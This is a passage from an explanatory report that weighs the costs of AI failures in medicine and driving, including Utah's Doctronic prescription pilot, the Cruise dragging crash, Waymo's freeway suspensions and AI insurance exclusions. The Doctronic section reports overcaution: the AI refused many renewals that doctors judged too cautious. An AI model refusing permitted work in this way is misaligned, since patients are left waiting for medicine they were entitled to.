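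Doctors also disagree with each other. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. This is a better comparison than measuring the AI's 97 percent against a hypothetical 100 percent. It still doesn't show that the AI's mistakes are no worse than a doctor's, and the chest X-ray studies found that equal numbers of misses can differ in severity. Doctronic's own analysis of the disagreements is mildly reassuring about severity. At about three months, the company had rated the reported cases as no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

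### No adverse events in a few hundred renewals

Doctronic also reports no adverse events. By the rule of three, zero adverse events in 600 renewals is compatible with a true rate of one harmed patient in 200. A service with that rate would harm 5,000 people in a million renewals.

The real limit is weaker for two reasons. First, at least for most of this period, a doctor had to approve each renewal before the pharmacy received it. The clean record therefore reflects the AI and the doctor working together, and is hardly evidence of how the AI will perform alone. Second, the agreement requires Doctronic to report only the harm it becomes aware of. A patient who bleeds internally six weeks after a renewal goes to a hospital, which may never learn who renewed the prescription. If the company learned of one harm in ten, its clean record would be compatible with harm to 5 percent of patients.

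That is an upper limit, and the true rate is very probably much lower. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, said that most of the medicines are low risk. The list includes vitamins, antihistamines and fluoride. But most of the danger probably comes from a few drugs, and a few hundred renewals spread over 190 medicines will include only a handful for each.

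The later reviews may catch few harmful renewals. If the AI made 10,000 renewals a month in the third phase and 20 were harmful, a sample of 5 to 10 percent would contain one or two of the 20, and a doctor who saw only the AI's notes might not recognise those as harmful. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, objects that human review becomes occasional just as the AI begins to act alone.

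### Harmful renewals and needless refusals

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found many of its refusals too cautious. With a lower threshold for approval, fewer patients would wait for a doctor they didn't need, but more would receive a medicine that a doctor would have questioned.

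If a needless referral to a doctor costs $39, the 87 in the table cost about $3,400. The 22 doubtful renewals would cost more than that if they each did $155 of harm on average. Most may do no harm, but a single stomach bleed would cost far more than $3,400. If a harmful renewal costs $10,000 on average, then by the threshold formula given earlier, the AI should renew only when the chance of harm is below about 0.4 percent. The clean record cannot establish that its renewals meet even that standard.

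A refusal does this little harm only if the patient soon gets the medicine elsewhere. Someone who takes a blood thinner to prevent strokes may have a stroke if she runs out. With such drugs, wrongly refusing the medicine and wrongly supplying it can both be fatal, so a cautious system is not necessarily safe. The pilot's free video visit reduces the risk if the patient accepts it and a doctor is available in time.

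### The case for access

Supporters compare using the AI with going without medicine. In its May 2026 memorandum on the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 22.1 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and says a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. It also cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed.

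Easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, which would be 37,500 deaths a year. But he includes people who cannot afford the medicine, and the $4 renewal fee does not cover the drug itself. People also stop taking medicines because of side effects or because they feel well, and an AI service will help them less.

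The service's benefit depends on who uses it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that running out of medicine seriously harms 20 in every 1,000 patients, and that AI renewals harm 3 more patients per 1,000 than doctors' renewals would. The service would then prevent more harm than it caused only if more than 15 percent of its users would otherwise have run out. A patient who already has a doctor and uses the AI to save a telephone call gains convenience but loses the chance that the doctor would notice a problem. According to the memorandum, nobody yet knows how the pilot's users differ from other patients.

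Nobody has measured what round-the-clock service achieves either. At about three months, the state had heard praise for it but had no robust evidence of benefit. As long as a doctor must approve every renewal, a request made at midnight may wait until morning. The agreement puts off measuring the time from request to renewal until the third phase. It does not require a count of people who ran out of medicine and never reached the service, or who failed its identity check and gave up, so the record leaves out the main benefit and one of the possible harms.

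### What a visit would have caught

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the programme immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the service opened. The board argued that every refill requires a new review of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that without one a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years. The American College of Physicians adds that a doctor can discover that a patient is getting worse when handling a refill request.

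The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the Associated Press the example of blood thinners, which are on the list and become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He often finds that patients' conditions have changed when he sees them after six months. The AI asks about such changes, but patients can report only what they know. Nonalgorithmic quotes a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article that found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

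The state's main defence is that it chose the medicines carefully. Its memorandum says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list attached to the agreement includes levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure. Nonalgorithmic says both need blood tests for safe use. The memorandum also proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list. The critics seem to be right that the exclusion is incomplete.

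They have less support for assuming that a doctor would have caught the problem. According to the memorandum, many clinics renew prescriptions from a queue with little review of recent tests, and Utah's pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill, often for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. The memorandum also concedes that these comparisons do not fully excuse the AI. A pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine her, and missing test results matter most in long-term illness. Nobody in the dispute has counted how often problems are caught during ordinary renewals. Reviewers could find out by applying the same checks to a random sample of renewals from ordinary clinics.

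The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined to suspend the pilot, noting that a doctor was still reviewing every refill, but the criticism had some effect. The memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and according to the state's slides, one drug has come off the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the memorandum proposed questions about bleeding before each refill, a visit to a doctor at about 90 days and a doctor's review twice a year after that. These rules would catch more of the cases Smith worries about, but they would also bring back some of the visits the service was meant to save.

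Utah is expanding its medical AI program before it has the results. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports new pilots in acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems have joined. Outside evaluators should help, since almost all the published figures on Doctronic come from the company. According to Nonalgorithmic, the state's check of those figures relies on ten volunteer clinicians.

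### AI as a second opinion in Nairobi

A much larger record comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, where an AI tool advised clinicians instead of replacing them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues at Penda and OpenAI, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compares clinicians who had the tool with those who did not. The tool read the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant a possible serious mistake, and the clinician had to look at the advice but could reject it.

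Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Among patients the clinics contacted afterwards, 3.8 percent in the AI group said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Both results can be true, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. Wrongly prescribing an antibiotic for a cold, for example, rarely changes how the patient feels a week later. The tool may also have improved the notes more than the care. The reviewers judged visits from the written record, so a clinician reminded by the software to record a temperature would look more careful to them. The study supports using AI as a check on clinicians, but over four-fifths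 of the errors remained, and the study cannot show how the software would perform alone.

### Eye screening and the appointment that follows

Software that screens for diabetic eye disease works alone. Wolf and colleagues tested one such program in 164 American patients aged 8 to 21 and reported the results in 2024. All 81 patients in the AI group completed an eye examination during a visit to their diabetes clinic. Of the patients referred to an eye doctor instead, 22 percent completed one within six months.

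The software flagged 25 of the 81 patients, and 16 of those (64 percent) saw an eye doctor. In the referral group, about 18 patients saw one. Specialists saw about as many young people from each group, but those from the AI group were the ones whose photographs suggested a problem. This is an advantage where specialists are scarce, and the Johns Hopkins records described earlier are consistent with it. But although all 81 patients were screened, nine of the 25 who were flagged did not get the follow-up they needed.

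## Case reports of rare failures and what they cost

Trials and operating records produce averages, and they contain too few catastrophic failures to show what one costs. Investigators can instead trace a single failure from the first mistake to the last payment. Among the best-documented failures of driverless taxis, one badly injured a pedestrian, and another hurt nobody but still stopped a service in five cities.

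### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

In September 2023 Cruise had good safety figures. PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* gives the company's estimate that its cars had 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers and were the main cause of 94 percent fewer. IoT World Today reports that the human baseline covered only the overall crash rate, not fault or the risk of injury, so the 65 percent is the firmer figure. Cruise's data came from about a million driverless miles. By the rule of three, a million miles without a catastrophe would still be compatible with a rate of one every 330,000 miles.

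About a week later, on the evening of October 2, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024), both cars pulled away when the light turned green. A woman then walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles an hour without braking, and its driver fled.

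The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped within two seconds. Almost immediately it set off again to get out of the traffic lane, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour before the software detected a problem with the wheels and stopped the car. She survived with severe injuries.

The engineering firm Exponent investigated why the car moved off, and its analysis is attached to a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. The software was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one, but to pull over after a side collision. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and classed the collision as a side impact. The car was already in the outermost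 lane, where it was supposed to end up, but a labelling error in its map led the software to keep going. One camera showed her legs the whole time, but the software did not recognise them.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. Koopman is more critical of the Cruise car, which had sped up while she was in the crosswalk in front of it, where California law requires drivers to slow down. He calculates that the car would have stopped just in time if it had braked the instant she landed in its lane. Few people brake instantly, so both may be right. Neither conclusion excuses the car for moving again and dragging her. The only human driver involved that evening left her badly injured in the road, but a careful driver would have avoided the dragging. Exponent says an alert driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

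The decision to pull over meant weighing the risk of blocking traffic for no reason against the risk of driving off with somebody underneath the car. San Francisco's emergency services had complained for months about robotaxis blocking traffic, and Koopman suspects that these complaints led Cruise to make its cars move quickly. Suppose that waiting for a remote worker's approval would delay 50 other cars by two and a half minutes each. At $20 an hour, the delay would cost about $42. If driving off with somebody underneath costs $10 million, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of somebody being there is above one in 240,000. The chance is surely higher than that after a collision with an object that the software can't identify.

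### What Cruise told its regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues in an online chat that the car had dragged the woman. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which wrote the main report in Cruise's filing, found that more than 100 employees knew this before the company met regulators later that day. Cruise staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and let officials ask questions. In three of the four meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Reporters saw a version that ended before the Cruise car reached the woman.

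Cruise also left the dragging out of the written reports it sent to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began reviewing the full video on October 13 and suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on October 24. Cruise did not describe the dragging in a written report to NHTSA until after the suspension.

Sources disagree on whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone. The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. When Cruise settled a criminal case in November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting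 A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding, although companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial.

### The cost of the crash and the cost of the concealment

Fortune (2024) confirmed that Cruise settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty for the incomplete reports, and the criminal case added a $500,000 fine. Newsday reports that Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. The company also lost most of its leaders and cut about a quarter of its workforce. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, and General Motors' *GM releases full-year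 and fourth-quarter 2024 results and 2025 guidance* (2025) lists a $500 million charge for that decision.

| | Amount | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the woman | $8–12 million | Crash |
| Federal civil penalty | $1.5 million | Concealment |
| Federal criminal fine | $0.5 million | Concealment |
| Recall of 950 cars | Unknown | Crash |
| Months without service, job cuts | Unknown | Both |
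| GM's charge for ending robotaxi funding | $500 million | Disputed |

According to Fortune (2024), Cruise also faced a state fine of up to $1.5 million over the alleged cover-up and offered to pay $75,000 instead. If Cruise paid the full amount, the penalties for concealment would total $3.5 million, less than half of the smallest reported settlement.

The settlement is an imperfect measure of the harm the Cruise car did. It doesn't separate the injuries caused by the dragging from those the Nissan had already caused. The Nissan's driver had not been caught when Koopman wrote, so the woman could readily get compensation only from Cruise. A large company may also pay more to settle a case quickly than a court would award.

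The lost service probably cost far more than the settlement, and most of the argument over the two causes is about who or what to blame for that loss. The DMV let Cruise keep its driverless cars on the road for three weeks after the crash. Koopman thinks the suspension was arguably more a reaction to feeling duped than to the crash itself, and Quinn Emanuel calls it a "self-inflicted wound". This suggests that most of the suspension's cost came from the concealment.

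But an honest account on October 3 might also have led to a suspension. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the DMV limited the number of cars the company could operate. Three years later, the DMV barred Waymo from freeways over a fault that had injured nobody. If Cruise had been frank, it would probably still have faced some restriction, though perhaps a narrower or shorter one. Only the difference between that restriction and the actual suspension resulted from the concealment.

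It is even harder to say how much either cause contributed to GM's withdrawal. General Motors' *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024) cites growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and does not mention the crash. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year, which would have been a strong reason to leave even without the crash. But Cruise had been off the road for months while Waymo kept operating, so the crash and its aftermath may have made it harder to compete.

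One way to divide such a loss is to estimate how much the crash and concealment changed its probability. If the chance of GM closing the business was 50 percent without these events and 90 percent with them, their share of the $500 million would be 40 percent, or $200 million, which is about 20 times the settlement. Both percentages are guesses, and different guesses could make the share almost nothing or almost the full $500 million.

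The total should not include the money GM had already invested in Cruise. GM had spent it before deciding to leave, and S&P Global reports that GM planned to use Cruise's expertise in its own cars. The crash could destroy only the future value of the business, which may have been much more or much less than GM had invested.

The table also leaves out a harm to the public. If Cruise's cars really did have 65 percent fewer collisions than ride-hail drivers, then taking them off the road moved their passengers into cars that crash more often, and each extra month without service led to more ordinary crashes.

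### Waymo's freeway suspensions

Waymo had no comparable injury on freeways in 2026, but it twice had to stop driverless freeway trips nationwide. It had begun offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere and gradually resumed them from late July. During the pause, it recalled nearly 4,000 cars to fix the problem.

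Despite the fix, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on November 5. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) adds that another car appeared to try to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. On November 11 the DMV declared the company's driverless freeway trips an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them. Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

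Most people would recognise a closed lane and stay behind a line of police cars. Some drivers do enter closures by mistake, and if three did so at the same place, one would suspect the road signs. But when three copies of one program do so, months after similar incidents elsewhere, a shared fault in the program is more likely.

The DMV's order applies only in California, but Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets, presumably because a car in Phoenix has much the same software as one in San Francisco. If a human taxi driver enters a closure, the police may fine that driver, but other drivers keep working. In the Wuhan outage described earlier, a system failure stopped the cars themselves. Waymo's cars could still drive, but Waymo stopped freeway rides because nobody could be confident that any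 of the cars was free of the fault.

Waymo limited its loss by pausing only its freeway trips. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered these trips in five of its 13 areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Cruise had stopped every driverless trip in the country. A shared fault costs an operator much less if it can suspend its system for one type of road or scan than if it must shut down everything.

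Freeway riders still lost a good deal of service. The first pause lasted about two months, a sixth of the service's first year, and the second had no fixed end date because the DMV wanted evidence of an effective correction first. A comparison that credits an AI service for operating overnight should also count the weeks when it is suspended.

Waymo's losses are not public, but they can be roughly estimated. If one ride in ten would have used a freeway, and losing or slowing each of those rides costs Waymo and its passenger a combined $10, the pause costs about $500,000 a week. Ten weeks would cost $5 million, about half of what Cruise paid the woman its car dragged.

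Whether the pause was worth that much depends on the danger it removed. Suppose that without it, Waymo's cars would have entered construction zones twice a week. To justify the pause, each entry would need an expected cost of $250,000, equivalent to a one-in-40 chance of an injury costing $10 million. The cars' clean record does not rule out a risk that high, since even ten entries without an injury would be compatible with a risk of up to about one in four.

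The calculation probably understates the case for stopping. A car moving at freeway speed among road workers could kill several of them, and the number of dangerous trips would have grown with the fleet. The DMV also had evidence that the first correction had failed, so it had little reason to trust a second one without testing.

### Missing invitations to breast screening

The clearest medical example of one failure affecting many patients did not involve AI. On May 2, 2018, the British health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that a fault in a computer algorithm had left about 450,000 women in England, aged 68 to 71, without their last invitation to breast screening. The fault had supposedly existed since 2009. Cancer Research UK's *450000 women missed out on breast screening appointments due to computer error* (2018) reported an estimate that the fault had shortened 135 to 270 lives.

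Almost all of this turned out to be wrong. The table combines official estimates from the National Audit Office (2019) with the finding of the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018).

| Date | Women thought to have missed an invitation |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | 450,000 |
| June 2018 | 174,000 |
| Later revision | 122,000 |
| Independent review, December 2018 | About 5,000 |

Screening units invited women in groups every three years, so many women had their last screen well before their 71st birthday. In November 2013 officials issued a new specification that called for screening every 36 months until a woman reached 71. According to the review, they probably wrote this by mistake. They did not tell the screening units to change anything, and nobody checked whether the software could meet the specification. Officials later compared the invitations with the specification and found a very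 large number missing, partly because they also applied it to the years before it existed.

The software had mostly worked as its designers intended. The 5,000 women who actually missed an invitation did so mainly because staff made errors while using two separate, complicated computer systems. An algorithm that selected women for a research trial also did not fit the way units sent out invitations. Because staff errors caused much of the failure, replacing the software with careful clerks might not have helped.

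If each missed invitation carried the risk assumed in the first estimate, 5,000 of them would have shortened about two or three lives, not 135 to 270. That is still serious harm, and the women could not have noticed the error because they were not expecting a letter. A fault that makes software wrongly clear scans could go unnoticed for the same reason.

The announcement itself acted as a large-scale false alarm. Staff worked evenings and weekends to screen the women who came forward, and the review found that many women were anxious until they had their results. If each of 100,000 women lost only a tenth of a day of full health to worry, the total would be about 27 QALYs, nearly as much as three women each losing ten years of life. Officials had good reason to act quickly, but a day spent checking the specification against the software might have prevented most of that harm.

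### How often such losses happen

These cases show how large a loss can be, but not how often one occurs. According to Cruise's filing, the October crash was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. Dividing a $10 million settlement by five million miles gives $2 a mile, twice the saving from removing the driver in the invented taxi comparison. But a first injury after five million miles is compatible with a true rate between one in 200 million miles and one in 1.4 million. The cost could therefore be as low as 5 cents a mile, well below the saving, or as high as $7, well above it, so a city could use this crash to argue either that robotaxis are worthwhile or that they are not.

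Choosing Cruise because of its crash also biases the estimated rate upward. The crash, in which a robotaxi dragged a person, led to an investigation of more than 100 pages, and operators without such a crash don't get that scrutiny. Including all their miles would lower the estimate. Successes are also harder to see than failures, as Lehner and Yeo point out about cancers found thanks to AI. A pedestrian usually never learns that a robotaxi avoided a crash in which a human driver would have killed them.

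Case reports probably under-represent failures that are hard to notice. The Cruise car recorded its crash on video, and fire and police officers saw the scene, yet the public did not at first realise that the car had dragged the woman. If software misses the same kind of tumour in 50 hospitals, each hospital may see only one or two late diagnoses and treat them as bad luck. There are few well-documented cases of medical AI repeating a harmful error across many patients, but this is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because few hospitals can detect them.

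## Insurance terms and court awards

Insurers have to price rare failures before they happen, and courts price them afterwards, but neither price equals the harm to society. An insurer counts only what its policy would pay, and a court award depends partly on whom the victim can sue and how much that defendant can afford.

### What the new AI exclusions say

Most American businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. Until recently the standard wording did not mention AI, so insurers covered losses from AI without having priced them. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the forms that most insurers build on, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler,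 2026) lists three of these clauses.

| Clause | What it excludes if generative AI caused it |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies covering a firm's products and completed work |

Lyons reports that CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses". A chatbot that questions patients before renewing a prescription would probably fit that definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers breast-screening software that scores each scan from 1 to 10, but a lawyer could argue that a score is a response. General liability policies usually don't cover car crashes or medical treatment, which fall under other kinds of insurance, so these clauses probably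 matter more to companies that make AI systems than to the hospitals and taxi firms that use them.

Some insurers want broader exclusions. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a clause the insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed that would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a business could lose its cover because a claimant wrongly alleged that AI was involved.

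More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April. The insurers include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. But a filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, and AIG says it has no current plans to do so. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that nobody will know how widely insurers use the exclusions until policies come up for renewal.

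### Why insurers worry about accumulation

Insurers use *accumulation* to mean correlated losses across many clients, such as thousands of unrelated businesses that run the same model. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers cannot afford a mistake that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

The invented taxi fleet described earlier had the same problem within one company, but its insurer knew that the 1,000 vehicles shared software. An insurer with 1,000 separate clients may not know which of them use the same model. CSIS cites a survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, which found that insurers collect little information about their clients' use of AI. Even with a limit of $1 million per client, the insurer could owe up to $1 billion if all 1,000 clients have claims at once.

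Insurers that do sell AI cover keep their limits low. CSIS puts the top limits for specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warned investors a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

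None of this shows that the expected harm is high. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that there had been very few claims so far (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The Lloyd's survey also describes most of its answers as opinion rather than data. If an insurer thinks a shared fault that costs $1 billion could happen anywhere from once in 10,000 years to once in 100, its expected claims range from $100,000 to $10 million a year. If it can't narrow that range, it may refuse the risk even if the true figure is $100,000.

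The largest AI losses that CSIS lists also provide little evidence about medicine or transport, because they concern copyright, defamation and fraud. The listed losses range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by an airline's chatbot, to a $1.5 billion settlement.

### The case against broad exclusions

Doyle argues that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". His colleague Nick Studer explains that AI is becoming impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. If a nurse gives the wrong dose after reading an AI summary of a doctor's unclear notes, an insurer and a hospital could argue for years about whether AI caused the harm. The problem is real, although Marsh makes its money arranging cover for clients and so has an interest in keeping policies broad.

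*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that policies silent on AI could also lead to disputed claims. A narrow exclusion that named particular uses of AI would probably cause fewer disputes than either leaving AI out or using W.R. Berkley's wording.

CSIS mainly worries that exclusions will slow AI adoption, because many businesses treat an activity they cannot insure as effectively prohibited. This is plausible for a small clinic, which could not survive a large claim, but less so for the biggest companies, which can set aside money to insure themselves. CSIS also reproduces a table of 14 AI risks against eight kinds of insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. The gap in cover is smaller than this suggests, since a business needs only one policy to cover each risk. Bodily injury from a defective AI system, the risk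 that matters most in medicine and transport, was still insurable under two kinds of policy when the table appeared in October 2025. The new ISO clauses could remove that cover for generative systems.

Slower adoption is a loss only if the AI system is better than its comparator. In the invented screening programme, a year without System A would cost $3.9 million, while a year without System B would save $3.6 million. An insurance exclusion that applies to both systems keeps out System A as well as System B, which a premium based on each system's record would not do.

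### Pricing driverless miles

Motor insurers have more data because crashes are common and mileage is recorded. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that the insurer Lemonade charges Tesla drivers about 50 percent less per mile when they use Full Self-Driving, software that drives the car while a person supervises. A driver who used it for half of her miles would pay about a quarter less overall.

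The discount suggests that Lemonade expects cheaper claims on those miles, but it's weak evidence about driverless cars because a person is still watching the road. Drivers may also turn the software on mainly where driving is easy, and Lemonade may be accepting a lower profit to win customers. Most importantly, a personal motor policy pays only up to a limit. A crash that leads to a $200 million award costs the driver's insurer no more than one that just reaches the limit, so the discount is almost no evidence about rare, very large harms.

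NAMIC's demand for data on severity and repair costs, which Washington reports, follows from a simple formula:

> expected claims per mile = claims per mile × average cost of a claim.

If human drivers have four claims per million miles at an average of $10,000, their claims cost 4 cents a mile. An automated car with half as many claims would cost as much to insure if its average claim were $20,000, perhaps because a minor bump destroys an expensive sensor. In the Swiss Re comparison, Waymo's average property damage claim would have to cost more than eight times as much as a human driver's to offset its lower claim frequency. But that comparison covers only damage to other people's property, not repairs to Waymo's own cars.

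Rare, very large awards make severity even harder to estimate. One $50 million award per billion miles would add 5 cents a mile, more than all the ordinary claims in the example. Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to show how often such awards will occur. Two insurers could therefore agree on how often the cars crash and still quote very different premiums.

PYMNTS reports that 38 US states have liability coverage rules for autonomous vehicles, with minimums ranging from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. An ordinary driver in California needs $60,000 of coverage for injuries in one crash, about an eightieth as much. Cruise paid at least $8 million to the woman its car dragged, which is more than California's $5 million minimum would have covered.

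### Cover for AI that diagnoses or prescribes

American medicine normally uses two kinds of liability insurance. A doctor's malpractice policy pays when the doctor's negligence harms a patient, and many doctors carry limits of $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. A manufacturer's product liability policy pays when a defective device harms a patient. An AI system that diagnoses or prescribes does a doctor's work but is sold as a product, so a hospital has to make sure that at least one kind of policy covers the system's mistakes.

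If a doctor signs every report, the doctor's own insurance may cover a claim. If the system works alone, the maker can accept liability, as the maker of the eye-screening system IDx-DR does. A hospital or maker can also buy a specialist policy. CSIS describes one from Armilla that covers AI errors up to $25 million, and says another company, AIUC, offers coverage up to $50 million.

These limits are generous for a single mistake but not for a fault that affects many patients. Ahsen and colleagues put the average payout for a missed breast cancer at roughly $0.8 million to $1.2 million, close to the per-claim limit of one doctor's policy. If the same software missed the same kind of tumour in 50 women, the claims would total $38 million to $58 million, which could exhaust the largest specialist policy.

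The reinsurer Munich Re sells a different kind of cover, which pays when an AI system's performance falls below an agreed level. In a breast-screening programme, this would work better for false alarms than for missed cancers, because missed cancers take years to show up.

Contracts often leave the hospital with most of the risk. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS says other large AI developers offer similar terms. Suppose the maker of screening software used such a contract and charged the £2.02 licence fee from the British economic model. A programme screening 10,000 women a month would pay about £242,000 a year. The month-long fault described earlier, with 70 missed cancers, would cost £2.8 million, so the programme could recover less than 9 percent of that from the maker.

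A patient is not a party to that contract and could sue the maker directly. But British law mostly does not treat AI as a product, so the patient would have to prove negligence, according to CSIS.

### The Florida verdict against Tesla

The best-known court award over automated driving came from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was severely injured.

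Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who testified at the trial, said in a podcast that the car had detected the end of the road and the parked vehicle but did not warn McGee or brake. Tesla blamed McGee, who had kept his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury found him 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

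The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides's death and $70 million for Angulo's injuries. Tesla owed only its 33 percent share of this, or $42.57 million. The jury then added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Punitive damages made up 82 percent of Tesla's $242.57 million total.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a page last updated in July, lists the case as pending. Much of the dispute is about a Florida law that limits punitive damages to three times the compensation awarded. In its motion to the trial court, Tesla (2025) argued that the limit applies to its own share of the compensation, which would cap punitive damages at $127.71 million. If the limit applies to the full $129 million, the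 cap is $387 million and the $200 million punitive award is allowed.

Tesla also argued that the Constitution limits punitive damages in this case to no more than the compensation it owes. It argued too that the jury's $129 million should have been at most $69 million. The table shows what Tesla would pay if the court accepted different combinations of its arguments.

| Result on appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
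|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200.0 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| Same limit, with losses reduced to $69 million | $22.8 million | $22.8 million | $45.5 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | $0 | $42.6 million |
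| Tesla not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

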